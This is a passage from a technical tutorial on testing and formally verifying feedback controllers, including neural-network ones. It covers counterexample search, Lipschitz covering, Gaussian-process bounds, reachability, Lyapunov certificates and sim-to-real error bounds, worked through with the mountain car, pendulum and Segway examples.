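The problem may be easier than its size suggests. The car's acceleration depends linearly on the sensor reading, up to a cap, so the outcome should depend on the readings in a fairly simple way. A single test with a constant sensor offset would have found a much worse violation than the search did. If the sensor reads 5.5 throughout, the car heads for 5.5 although the obstacle is at 5. Given enough time to settle, it ends 0.5 too far, a violation about 36 times deeper than the one the search found. The best result in 100 dimensions was therefore probably far from the worst case.

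This suggests using physical reasoning to reduce the number of dimensions before trying random combinations. A constant offset, a slow drift and a single pulse each take only a few numbers to describe, and they cover common sensor faults. If the signal needs many independent values and the loop is smooth, gradient methods have the advantage because their backward pass does not get longer with more inputs.

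### Many copies of one failure

A search that continues after its first counterexample tends to stay nearby, because the values are low there. The mountain-car controller that backs up only once fails at every power below about 0.00106. A search could return 150 counterexamples from that region, all with the same cause, and fixing the controller's behaviour at low power would remove them all. The counts reported by Ghosh and colleagues and by Shahrooei and colleagues do not separate such repeats from new kinds of failure.

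Grouping counterexamples by their distance in w helps, but it can split one wide region into several groups or merge two causes that happen to lie close together. It is better to compare what happened in the runs as well:

- which predicate determined the robustness value
- when the violation occurred
- where the last recoverable state was, if an expert controller is available

To push the search elsewhere, the tester can raise the robustness value artificially around each known failure, for example by minimising

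φ(w) + c·exp(−d²/2r²)

where d is the scaled distance to the nearest known counterexample, c is the size of the penalty and r its reach. If r is too large, the penalty can hide a different failure next door, so it is worth repeating the search with a smaller one.

ConBO-LS searches for a violation of any requirement on a list. When it finds one, it removes that requirement and continues with the rest. This finds at most one failure per requirement, so if the controller can violate a requirement in two separate ways, finding the second takes another search.

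### When to stop, and what an empty search means

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as the competition's 1,500 simulations. Another is to stop when the search no longer makes progress. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 rounds of simulated annealing without a lower robustness value as a sign of a local minimum. Restarting from a new condition is then usually more useful than running another 300 rounds. Yaghoubi and Fainekos switch to gradient steps sooner, after 50 random samples or 30 annealing steps without improvement.

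None of these rules shows that the range contains no failure. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring* used requirements for which simulated annealing had found violations in 55% to 90% of 1,000 trials. In the other 10% to 45%, the search ended without finding a counterexample, although one existed. If each search had a 55% chance of success, five independent searches would all miss with probability 0.45⁵, or about 2%. But the tester does not know this chance for an undiscovered failure, and for some failures it is close to zero. On the steam condenser, random sampling and simulated annealing each used about 30,000 simulations without finding the violation that gradient steps found in every trial. No tool in the 2026 competition found a violation of that requirement.

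The bounds on the failure rate from the previous section need randomly drawn conditions, so the runs of a guided search also can't support them. Part-X, another method in the competition, tries to fill this gap by dividing the range into boxes, fitting a Gaussian process in each one and estimating the share of the range that fails, with 95% bounds. Its results need care, because for one gearbox requirement Khandait and colleagues report an upper bound of zero for the failing share even though Part-X found counterexamples in all ten trials. Random sampling needed only 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the same requirement, which suggests that more than 1% of the inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues do little to analyse these bounds. Ghosh and colleagues prove the stronger result that their search can verify a controller under certain assumptions, which the next section examines.

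A tester can measure how well the search finds a known kind of failure by planting a fault and running the search 20 times without using the fault's location. For example, the controller could be changed to push the wrong way when the power is between 0.0012 and 0.0013. If the search finds this fault in only eight trials, then a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the controller has no real fault of that size. Even if the search found the planted fault all 20 times, the result would apply only to faults that change the robustness value in a similar way.

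## Proving a claim for the whole range

To rule out counterexamples that a search may have missed, the tester needs either an assumption that links the tested conditions to the untested ones between them, or equations that describe all of the conditions at once. There are four main routes:

| Route | What the tester must know | What a successful proof gives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | How fast the robustness value can change | No failure in any cell with a large enough margin | The number of runs, which multiplies with each added quantity |
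| Gaussian-process bound | A limit on the norm of each predicate | No failure in the range, with a stated probability | Thousands of runs, and a norm that tests cannot confirm |
| Reachability | The equations of the machine and the network | A set that contains every possible run of a given length | Splitting the range into many boxes |
| Lyapunov certificate | The same equations, and a function that falls along every run | A region of starting states that is safe for unlimited time | Finding and checking the function |

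All four lead to statements about a simulator or a set of equations. These statements hold for a physical machine only if its behaviour stays within the model and error bounds the tester assumed.

### Covering the range with cells

Suppose that the robustness value φ changes by at most L times the largest change in any quantity in w, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. The tester divides the range into cells of half-width h and runs the condition at the centre of each. Every other condition in a cell is within h of the centre in each quantity, so its φ is at most L·h lower. If φ at the centre is above L·h, the whole cell is safe.

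Suppose there are five quantities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and L = 1. Ten cells per quantity give h = 0.05, so the tester needs 100,000 runs, each with a margin just above 0.05. If the controller's margin is only just above 0.005, the grid needs 100 cells per quantity, or 10 billion runs. At one run per second, the first grid takes about 28 hours and the second about 317 years.

If the tester instead draws the conditions for the 100,000 runs at random and every run succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. This bound needs no assumption about L, but it still allows failures, whereas the grid rules them all out if L is right.

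The cells can differ in size. With L = 1, a margin of 0.3 at the centre rules out failure in any cell with a half-width below 0.3. The tester can therefore start with large cells and split only those whose margin is too small for their size, so the amount of testing depends mainly on how much of the range is close to failing. A cell that is still unresolved when the budget runs out may contain a failure, or its margin may just be small.

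#### Where L comes from

Comparing the values at neighbouring test conditions gives an estimate of L that may be too low, because the steepest slope may lie between them. A calculated upper bound on L is usually too large to be useful, even when the actual runs converge. For example, if one time step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of 1.1, then 100 steps can increase it by a factor of almost 14,000.

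Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) avoid this in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* by covering individual controller decisions instead of whole runs. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action and then plans again. This is slow, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the planner's commands for a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor's state is four concentrations, and the command sets the concentration of one substance in the feed.

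They designed the planner to keep the reactor within its limits even if every command is wrong by up to 0.05, a tenth of the permitted range. The network then only has to stay within 0.05 of the planner everywhere. If it is within 0.01 at every training point, the training points have to lie close enough together that the difference cannot grow by more than 0.04 between them:

distance to the nearest training point ≤ (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006

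Here 3.15 and 3.5 are the Lipschitz constants of the planner and the network. Covering the reactor's states at this distance took 6,417,883 points. In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, the network's command never differed from the planner's by more than 0.0009. The network took 0.59 milliseconds on average to compute a command, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the planner.

The network's constant is a proven upper limit because Alsmeier and colleagues restricted the weights during training. The planner's constant is only an estimate from slopes at 10,000 points. The largest error at the training points was 0.0014, below the permitted 0.01, so the argument would still hold if the planner's true constant were as high as 4.6. If the true constant were twice the estimate, a cover designed for it would need about 30 million points.

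The theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same region of smooth planner behaviour as the state being considered. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the spacing of the points does not ensure this. The proof for the reactor therefore depends on two unproven conditions, although the simulations are consistent with its conclusion.

The constants also show why covering whole runs would not have worked. One step of the reactor with the network can increase the distance between two states by a factor of up to 1.11 + 0.05 × 3.5 ≈ 1.29, where 1.11 and 0.05 describe how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the command. Over 160 steps, the bound on this factor grows to more than 10¹⁷, although the simulated runs all approached the same target.

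Covering single decisions also restricts the planner, which has to keep a distance from the limits to allow for the network's errors. This distance grows with each planned step, and by the last step it takes up about a quarter of each concentration's permitted range.

### The 2018 theorem

A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues turns the lower bound m − b·σ from their search into a proof if b is large enough. For a rule with q predicates, it sets

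b = B₁ + … + B_q + 4s·√(1 + ln(1/δ) + I)

where Bᵢ is an upper limit on the norm of predicate i, s is the noise level of the measured values and I measures how much the tests have revealed about the predicates. If the combined lower bound for the rule is positive over the whole of W, the controller meets the rule throughout W with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the simulator and controller are deterministic, there is no noise, so the second term disappears. The proof then depends entirely on the limits Bᵢ.

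#### What the norm limits

The norm measures how large and how variable a function is, relative to the correlation that the Gaussian process assumes. For the correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²) used earlier, with values scaled to a prior variance of 1, a function with norm B has two properties:

- Its size never exceeds B.
- Between two conditions a distance d apart, it changes by at most B·d/ℓ.

A limit on the norm implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ, so the theorem's assumption is at least as strong as the covering argument's. However, the Gaussian process can combine information from many tests, whereas a covering argument uses one test per cell.

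The five-point search example from the previous section shows how large b must be in a proof. The tester had found values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at z = 0, 2 and 4. At z = 3, the prediction was 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.59. A search may use any b, including the 0.2 in that example, but a proof needs a b at least as large as the function's norm. A function that reaches 0.9 has a norm of at least 0.9, so b must be at least 0.9, and the lower bound at z = 3 is at most 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.59 = −0.26. No test has failed, but the tests do not yet prove that z = 3 is safe.

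The smallest norm of any function that fits the results y is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), with K as before. If this exceeds the assumed B, then B is too low. Even if it does not, B may still be too low, because the function could vary sharply between the tests.

#### The time to the goal

One of the mountain car's predicates, μ₁, does not satisfy this assumption. The time to the goal is counted in whole steps, so μ₁ stays constant over part of the range and then jumps by 0.01. A function with a jump has no finite norm for this correlation. The tester could remove these small jumps by interpolating when the car crosses the goal line, but a larger problem would remain.

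When the car starts from rest on the valley floor and the controller always pushes in the direction of motion, an energy calculation gives about 93 steps to reach the goal at a power of 0.0011 and about 158 steps at 0.0010. The weaker car stalls on its first climb and needs another swing. The change happens at a power of about 0.00106. Just above this threshold, the car barely gets over the steep stretch, creeping past the point where the engine's push equals the pull of the slope. Each tenfold reduction in the power above this threshold adds about 28 steps. At exactly the threshold, the car would come to rest at that point and never reach the goal.

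A car with 0.000001 more than this power needs about 130 steps, so μ₁ is −0.3. At the exact power, μ₁ is −2.5. If the published power interval is scaled to a width of 1 and ℓ is 0.2, these two cars are 0.0005 apart, and B must be at least

2.2 × 0.2/0.0005 = 880

With b = 880, a predicted value of 0.2 counts as proved only where the Gaussian process's standard deviation is below 0.0002. Getting it that low would require closely spaced tests across the whole range. A tester who assumed a more ordinary B, such as 3, could get a positive lower bound and wrongly conclude that the claim was proved.

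Ghosh and colleagues state that predicates are typically smooth functions of the run and do not discuss this case. A different predicate could avoid the problem. For example, the car's energy as it passes the valley floor on its way right changes gradually with power and largely determines whether the car gets over the hill.

#### Runs and computation

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a finite number of runs is enough to verify a controller to any chosen accuracy ε. By their formula, this number is at least 8·(B₁ + … + B_q)²/ε². If the norms B₁, …, B_q add up to 3 and ε is 0.1, that is 7,200 runs. Verification can take fewer runs if the margins are large. Their own experiments used far fewer runs, but did not verify any controller.

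The proof also depends on finding the lowest value of the combined bound over W. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting many local searches from random points, but these can miss the minimum, and the tester may then declare the controller verified even though the bound is negative somewhere in W.

### Reachability

Reachability analysis works with sets of states instead of individual runs. The earlier grid calculation for the mountain car allowed any action and tested whether some controller could succeed. To verify a given controller, the tester takes a box of starting states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine can reach one step later. The tester repeats this for each step, so the sets cover every possible run. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, no run from the starting box can reach one.

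#### One step with intervals

Let x be the distance from a target and let the machine move according to x′ = x − g·u, with a gain g between 0.8 and 1.2. The controller is a network with one hidden neuron:

u = 1 − max(1 − 1.5x, 0)

It commands 1.5x, up to a limit of 1. The run starts with x between 0.4 and 0.8, and the machine must not overshoot to −0.65 or beyond. The calculation follows the intervals through the network and then through the equation of motion:

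1. 1 − 1.5x lies between −0.2 and 0.4.
2. The neuron's output, max(1 − 1.5x, 0), lies between 0 and 0.4.
3. The command u lies between 0.6 and 1.
4. The movement g·u lies between 0.48 and 1.2.
5. The new distance x′ lies between 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 and 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32.

This does not prove the claim, because −0.8 is beyond the limit. But the interval is too wide. Its lower end combines the smallest x with the largest command, and the controller never gives the largest command at the smallest x. Splitting the starting interval reduces the error:

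| Equal pieces of the starting interval | Enclosure of x′ | Is x′ always above −0.65? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 to 0.32 | Not proved |
| 2 | −0.68 to 0.12 | Not proved |
| 4 | −0.60 to 0.02 | Proved |

The true range is −0.53 to 0. The controller was safe, and the first two attempts failed only because the enclosures were too loose. An enclosure that crosses the limit is therefore not a counterexample, and the tester has to simulate conditions from the corresponding box to find out whether there is a real failure.

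#### Uncertain parameters as states

The tester can treat a constant such as the gain as an extra state variable that never changes, using the rule g′ = g. For the mountain car, adding the power, speed limit and goal position to the position and velocity would give a five-dimensional box.

A plain box loses the connection between the parameter and the motion it causes. In the example above, a machine that starts at x = 0.6 moves to −0.12 if the gain is 0.8 and to −0.48 if the gain is 1.2. The box for the next step pairs every x′ from −0.48 to −0.12 with every gain from 0.8 to 1.2, including −0.48 with a gain of 0.8, which cannot happen. These errors build up with each step. Reachability tools reduce them by using slanted shapes or polynomials that preserve some of the connection, and by splitting the range of the gain as well.

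The number of boxes grows as it does for a grid, so splitting each of five quantities into twenty pieces makes 3.2 million boxes. The ARCH competition has a separate category for verifying systems with neural-network controllers. Its test systems range from a pendulum with two state variables to a quadrotor with twelve. A robot arm controlled from camera images is much harder to verify, because the tester would also need equations for how each state of the scene produces an image.

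#### A failure that sampling would not find

Random tests can all pass even when a claim about the whole range is false. Suppose a mountain-car controller always pushes in the direction of motion, and the claim is that the car reaches the goal within 350 steps from rest on the valley floor, for every power between 0.0010 and 0.0015. The claim is false, because at a power of about 0.00106 the car balances on the slope until time runs out. Yet a million runs at randomly chosen powers would almost certainly all succeed.

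The band of powers in which this happens is about 10⁻¹⁴ wide, by the estimate of 28 steps for each tenfold reduction. About one random run in 50 billion would hit it. A reachability tool cannot complete the proof either, because however finely it splits the range, one box always contains both cars that get over the hill and cars that roll back.

This failure matters little in practice, since small disturbances would soon push a real car off the balance point. The tester can report a proof for the rest of the range and a bound on the width of the unresolved band. Without the energy calculation, however, the tester would find it hard to tell such a band from one where the enclosures are just too loose, or from a wider failure that the simulations missed.

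### Lyapunov certificates

Reachability follows runs for a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function covers unlimited time by assigning each state x a number V(x), which behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it has to satisfy

V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state in a region around the target, except the target itself. If this holds, and the dynamics and V are continuous, the machine converges to the target from every state in the set V ≤ ρ, provided that this set lies inside the region and no step can leave it.

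This last requirement matters because a run can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside it, just as a ball near a corner of a square tray can roll over the edge while still going downhill. A run that starts in the set V ≤ ρ cannot leave it, because V would have to rise.

The unstable tilt from the section on nominal conditions follows dx/dt = x + u, and the controller sets u = −2x, limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose the actuator delivers g·u, with a gain g between 0.75 and 1.25, and take V = x², which changes at the rate 2x·(x + g·u). At a tilt above 0.5, the command is at its limit, so V falls only if x < g. The certificate therefore covers tilts up to 1 at the nominal gain and up to 0.75 for the whole gain interval. It also covers a gain that changes during the run, because V has to fall at every moment for every permitted gain.

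The hard part is finding V. For the mountain car, the distance to the goal does not work, because the car has to back away first. The number of steps needed to reach the goal would be a valid certificate, because it falls by exactly one at each step. But calculating this number for every state takes as much work as solving the original problem, and the number has the same sharp changes near a power of 0.00106.

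#### The pendulum with uncertain input gain

Junnarkar and colleagues use neural networks for both V and the controller. The motor of their simulated pendulum is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal, with a torque limit of 1.02 times the maximum torque from gravity. For every state with V ≤ ρ and every input error within the 25% bound described earlier, they require that V does not rise at the next step, so it stays at or below ρ.

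During training, they test these conditions at random states and use gradient steps to search for states that violate them. Each violation adds to the training loss, and training adjusts both the controller and V to reduce that loss. After training, a program called α,β-CROWN checks the conditions over boxes of states. It works like the interval calculation above but computes tighter bounds, and it splits any box for which the bounds are inconclusive. To save time, Junnarkar and colleagues first search each candidate region for a counterexample and start the proof only if they find none.

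The table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

| Method | Certified area (rad²/s) | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, original controller | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and same V | 6.0 | 21 |
| V retrained, same controller | 7.1 | 106 |
| Controller and V both retrained | 8.1 | 115 |

For scale, an ellipse that extends 1 radian and 2.6 radians per second on either side of the upright position has an area of about 8.2.

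The first two rows concern the same controller. The older method replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the torque limit with simple quadratic bounds, which allow behaviour that the pendulum cannot show. Its small region therefore mostly reflects the looseness of the method, and a team that judged the controller by it would have underestimated the region where the controller works by a factor of more than seven. Retraining the controller and V together enlarged the region by another 35%.

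Junnarkar and colleagues' other experiment used a bounded disturbance instead of a gain error. The search found no violation within an area of 13.1, and the proof covered 12.5. The remaining 0.6 may be safe, or may contain a violation the search missed.

#### Limits of the pendulum proof

The controller has two internal memory values, and the certified area includes an angle and velocity if the combined state is in the region for at least one setting of this memory. A pendulum that starts in the area may therefore not be covered when the controller's memory is set to zero. To find out which starting angles and velocities are safe, the tester would need the part of the region for the memory values used at the start.

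The check also leaves out a very small neighbourhood of the upright position, because the program can only prove strict inequalities and the two sides are equal at the target. It therefore shows that the pendulum gets close to upright, but proving that it goes the rest of the way needs a separate argument.

The proof applies to equations that advance in steps of 0.01 seconds. It covers a real pendulum only if the differences between the pendulum and the equations, including those due to the time step, amount to an input error of at most 25% of the command. It therefore doesn't cover delays or changes in the pendulum's length.

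#### Limits on the input

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) build the actuator's limit into the network. The network ends with a hyperbolic tangent, whose value always lies between −1 and 1, multiplied by the largest permitted command. The controller's output therefore cannot exceed the actuator's limit, so the proof does not have to check the limit separately.

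The test case was a simulated electromagnet that holds an iron ball 7 millimetres away. The state consists of the magnetic flux, the gap and the ball's momentum. The gap could start up to 1.5 millimetres from its target, and the voltage could differ from its steady value by up to 2. dReal, an interval-based solver, checks whether V is positive and falls. It splits any box of values for which it cannot decide, and reports a possible violation if it still cannot decide at the smallest permitted box size.

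dReal confirmed both conditions throughout the box of states, apart from a small ball around the target. Near the target, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so even a slightly loose enclosure contains zero and proves nothing. Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues therefore used a linear approximation of the system and a limit on how much the true equations can deviate from it. In scaled units, the ball had a radius of 0.04, and their local argument worked for any radius below 0.062.

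The limit on the deviation depends on the second derivatives of the equations. Hu and colleagues used the largest values from densely sampled states, but the true maximum may be higher. The argument would fail if the true values were more than about 54% above the sampled ones, which seems unlikely in such a small ball but hasn't been ruled out. Interval arithmetic could rule it out by giving a guaranteed bound.

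The certified starts are those in the largest set V ≤ ρ that fits inside the box, so they do not fill the box. Hu and colleagues found that V also falls at many states outside this set, which suggests that the controller works from more starts than the certificate covers. A simulated run that succeeds from outside the set does not contradict the certificate, which rules out failures only for starts inside it.

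#### Certificates for a set of models

Instead of starting from known equations, Hu and colleagues assume a list of terms that may appear in them, such as sin x or the product of two state variables, and fit the coefficients to recorded data. Because the data are noisy, this leaves a set of possible models. In a further example, a pendulum, they required V to fall for every model in the set. They used 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in the measured rates of change, and confirmed the condition with dReal outside a small ball, as before.

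This brings the claim closer to a physical machine, because it covers every model of the assumed form that is consistent with the recordings. But the claim still depends on the list of terms. If the real pendulum has a kind of friction that is not on the list, there may be no model in the set that matches it.

More data did not make this proof easier. Hu and colleagues limit the total noise over all samples, and this limit rises from 0.1 for 50 samples to 0.45 for 1,000, the largest number for which they could still certify the controller. If they limited each error separately, additional samples could rule out models, as in the calculations of Hühnerbein and colleagues, but the set of models would be harder to describe.

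## Whether the result holds in deployment

A failure rate or a proof applies to the range, the distribution and the simulator for which the tester obtained it. It can be correct there and still mislead people about the machine in use, for any of five reasons:

| What differs in use | Mountain-car example | Can the tester correct the existing result? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions lie outside the test range | A cold battery cuts the power to 0.0008 | Only by counting every such run as a possible failure |
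| The range is right but the distribution is wrong | Most cars have weak batteries | Yes, if the size of the difference is known |
| The tests left out a quantity | The road is steeper | No, this takes new tests |
| A constant drifts during the run | The motor weakens as it heats up | Only if the tests or the proof allowed for drift |
| The simulator is wrong | The tyres slip | Yes, with measurements on the real machine |

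### Conditions outside the test range

When several quantities vary, slightly wider ranges in deployment can leave many conditions untested. Suppose each of the mountain car's five ranges is 20% wider in deployment than in the tests. The tests then cover 1/1.2⁵, or 40%, of the combined deployment range. If conditions in use are spread evenly over that range, 60% of runs start in conditions outside the tested ranges.

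The failure rate in use is at most

P(outside) + P(inside) × (failure rate inside)

If 200 random tests produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% inside the tested range but about 60% across all runs, because every run outside the range might fail. The controller may fail much less often than that, but the tests give no evidence that it does.

Service records can reduce the first term. If 299 randomly chosen runs in service all began inside the test range, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs begin outside it. The bound for all runs then falls to about 2.5%, provided that conditions inside the range are distributed as they were in the tests. We can be only 90% confident in this combined bound, because either part could be wrong. Service records cover only what someone measured, so a workshop might have to measure the power of a sample of cars.

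### The right range with the wrong distribution

A controller can fail far more often in use than in testing, even if conditions stay inside the test range. Suppose the tester drew conditions uniformly from all five ranges, but in use each quantity stays within one half of its range. The conditions in use then fill 1/32 of the test range, and each is 32 times as frequent as in the tests. All the failures could lie in that part, so the 1.5% bound on the failure rate rises to about 48%.

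The bound is so weak because only about six of the 200 tests would have fallen in the part that matters, and six successes are little evidence. Getting back to the 1.5% bound would take about 200 new runs drawn from that part.

The general rule uses the density ratio M, the largest factor by which any condition is more frequent in use than in the tests:

failure rate in use ≤ M × failure rate in the tests

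A second rule uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in the tests + total variation distance

In the example, this distance is 31/32, or about 97%, so the second rule is useless. It works better when only a few conditions are new. If 2% of cars have a motor that the tests never covered, M is infinite, but the distance can be as small as 2%, which gives a bound of 3.5%.

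A tester who does not know the distribution of conditions in deployment can try several plausible ones. *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers* (2019) did this for a neural network that steers a kite, using 1,388 random scenarios and uniform, normal, beta and Pareto distributions. A failure rate that hardly changes between distributions is reassuring, but only for the distributions tried.

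### Bounds that hold for every nearby distribution

A distributionally robust result covers every distribution within a stated distance of the one tested. Conformal prediction is a simple way to get such a result. If a tester runs the controller under 1,000 random conditions and sorts the robustness values, the next run from the same distribution has at least a 95% chance of a value no lower than the 50th lowest. This probability is an average over repetitions of the whole test, so it is weaker than 95% confidence in the result of one particular test.

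*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) uses a robust version of the method for machines that differ from their simulator. If the total variation distance is at most 0.02, the tester sets the target at 97% instead of 95% and uses about the 30th-lowest value instead of the 50th. If that value is positive, the next run in deployment has at least a 95% chance of success. Once the distance reaches 0.05, a 95% guarantee is impossible, because the shift alone could account for all the permitted failures.

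*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) applies the same rule separately to each region of the state space to correct for a shift that the controller itself causes. A controller that acts differently takes the machine to different states, so data collected with an old controller need this correction too.

#### Shifts that move every condition slightly

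Total variation distance can be large even when the shift is small. If five prototypes each have an exact power value, and cold weather lowers each value by 1%, the old and new sets may have no values in common. The distance is then 1, the largest possible.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far conditions have to move, on average, to turn the training distribution into the deployment distribution. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses this distance, ρ, to compare the two. If a loss changes by at most L times the change in conditions, its average is at most L·ρ higher in deployment than in training. L depends on which controllers training favours, so the method has to account for changes in L during training.

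If no condition moves by more than β, no robustness value falls by more than L·β, so the tester can bound the failure rate in deployment by counting every run with a margin of L·β or less as a failure. Suppose L is 2, β is 0.05 and all 200 random tests succeeded, but three had a margin of 0.1 or less. Counting those three as failures gives a failure rate in deployment of at most 3.8%, with 95% confidence. The average movement does not directly bound the failure rate, because even a tiny movement can turn a narrow success into a failure.

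All these results depend on a distance that the tester has to supply. Hashemi and colleagues let the user choose it. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, notes that it can be estimated from data. However, an estimate from summer runs does not limit how large the shift will be in winter.

### Omitted and drifting quantities

If a quantity had the same value in every test, all its other values lie outside the test range, and none of the bounds above covers them. A quick check is to vary that quantity and see how much the results change, starting with the runs that had the smallest margins.

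Drift can cause a failure even when the controller copes with every constant value. In the correction loop x′ = x − g·u, suppose the controller measures the gain with a small first push and then always orders u = x/ĝ, where ĝ is the measured gain. At any constant gain, it removes the whole error in one step. But if the gain is 0.5 while the motor is cold and 1.25 once it is warm, the controller later multiplies any new error by

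1 − 1.25/0.5 = −1.5

at every step, and the error grows. Tests at every constant gain from 0.5 to 1.25 would all succeed. The tester has to let the gain change within a run, or use a proof that allows this, such as the pendulum certificate by Junnarkar and colleagues.

### Subtracting the simulator's error from the margin

An error in the simulator can be treated as a loss of margin. Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, prove a theorem for rules of the "always" and "eventually" kind. It makes two assumptions:

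- Whatever the test condition, the real trajectory stays within ε of the simulated one at every moment, with probability at least 1 − λ.
- The robustness value changes by at most L times the largest distance between two trajectories.

If the lowest simulated robustness value in the test range is h*, the real value is at least h* − L·ε with probability 1 − λ. If h* ≥ L·ε, the machine therefore meets the rule with probability at least 1 − λ.

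They applied the theorem to a Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing machine. It had to drive to one goal and then switch to another while keeping its tilt below 0.7 radians. Each test condition specified the two goals and the time of the switch. The smallest margin that Bayesian optimisation found was 0.225 radians, at a tilt of 0.475. In 95% of 300 pairs of simulated and real runs, the tilt differed by at most 0.125 radians. With L = 1, subtracting this difference leaves a margin of 0.1. They concluded that the Segway stays below the tilt limit with a probability of at least 95%. It also did so in all seven real runs under the worst condition found.

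The calculation is a good example for testers to follow, but the evidence supports less than 95%. The value 0.225 comes from a search that Akella and colleagues assume found the true minimum. The gap of 0.125 has no confidence level. To be 95% confident of covering 95% of future gaps, they would have to use the ninth-largest of the 300 gaps instead of roughly the 16th-largest. The 300 pairs also mix different conditions, but the theorem requires the gap to hold in every condition, including the worst. The seven successes alone show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate in that condition is at least 65%.

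The printed formula for the gap adds up squared differences but does not take the square root. If the experiment used the formula as printed, a value of 0.125 corresponds to a difference in tilt of √0.125 ≈ 0.35 radians, which is more than the whole margin. It is more likely that the experiment took the square root and the text omits it, but confirming this would require checking the recorded gaps.

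*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) uses a similar idea to compare controllers. It uses runs of both the nominal system and the real one to bound how much a controller's risk can differ between them. A controller with larger margins in simulation can tolerate a larger difference.

### Adding the error to the simulator

The difference between a simulated and a real trajectory often grows during a run, so subtracting it can use up the whole margin. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the error over one step of the model instead:

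1. Put the robot in a random state and give it a random command.
2. Record the distance between its state one model step later and the simulator's prediction.
3. Repeat this N times and keep the largest distance.
4. In simulation, add a random disturbance of up to this size at every step, and test the controller there.

The largest of N randomly sampled gaps exceeds a new one with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is the zero-failure bound again, with a larger gap counting as a failure. For small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, the largest gap in 600 measurements was 0.198, so with 95% confidence the gap is no larger than that on at least 99.5% of steps. For a four-legged robot, the largest gap in 100 measurements bounds the gap on at least 97% of steps with the same confidence.

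Akella and colleagues then looked for a controller that succeeded in at least 99% of disturbed simulations, again with 95% confidence. They tried at least ten controllers for each machine, which made it more likely that one would pass by luck, but 20,000 further simulations of each chosen controller confirmed the result. On hardware, the controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all ten on the four-legged one. These runs alone put upper bounds of 7.2% and 26% on the failure rates.

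The guarantee for a single step does not carry over to a whole run. If steps were independent, a run of 200 steps would stay within the 99.5% gap with a probability of 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. With the 97% gap, the probability is 0.2%. An error larger than the gap may not cause a failure, but the proof no longer covers the run. As with the sensor errors in the braking example, disturbances drawn independently at each step almost never add up to a steady drift, such as one from a worn wheel. To test for drift, a tester can add disturbances that keep the same direction for a whole run.

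The size of the gap is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description. In one step of 0.033 seconds, the model of the wheeled robot can move at most 0.0066 metres and turn 0.10 radians. A disturbance of up to 0.198 in every direction would typically move the robot about half a metre within a second, in an arena whose grid squares are 0.4 metres wide. No controller could steer reliably against that, so the experiment probably scaled the disturbance in a way the paper does not describe.

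### Combining many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Testers can also use physical runs to correct a simulated success rate. Suppose a simulated arm succeeds in 80% of 2,000 runs. The tester then picks 50 more conditions at random and tries each one in the simulator and on the real arm. The simulated arm succeeds in 42 and the real arm in 37. The real arm's success rate is 10 percentage points lower, so the tester subtracts 10 points from the original 80% and estimates that the real arm would succeed 70% of the time.

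This method is called prediction-powered inference. Its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a closely related method, control variates, which scales the simulated results before subtracting them. With n paired runs, k further simulations and a correlation of ρ between the paired results, the variance of the estimate is

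(1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)) × the variance from physical runs alone

Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 removes only 25%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested two robot-arm models on picking up and placing objects. The table compares its results with those of Luo and colleagues.

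| Test | Paired results | Further simulated results | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, closest distance to another vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 physical runs |
| Arm with a diffusion policy | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | 90% interval 0.160 wide instead of 0.187 |
| Arm with π0 | 60 | About 2,100 | 0.59 | More than 20% fewer physical runs |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

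For the car, the variances give a 95% interval about 1.7 wide, compared with 4.0 from the 138 physical runs alone. The simulator in that test reconstructs recorded drives, which may explain the unusually high correlation.

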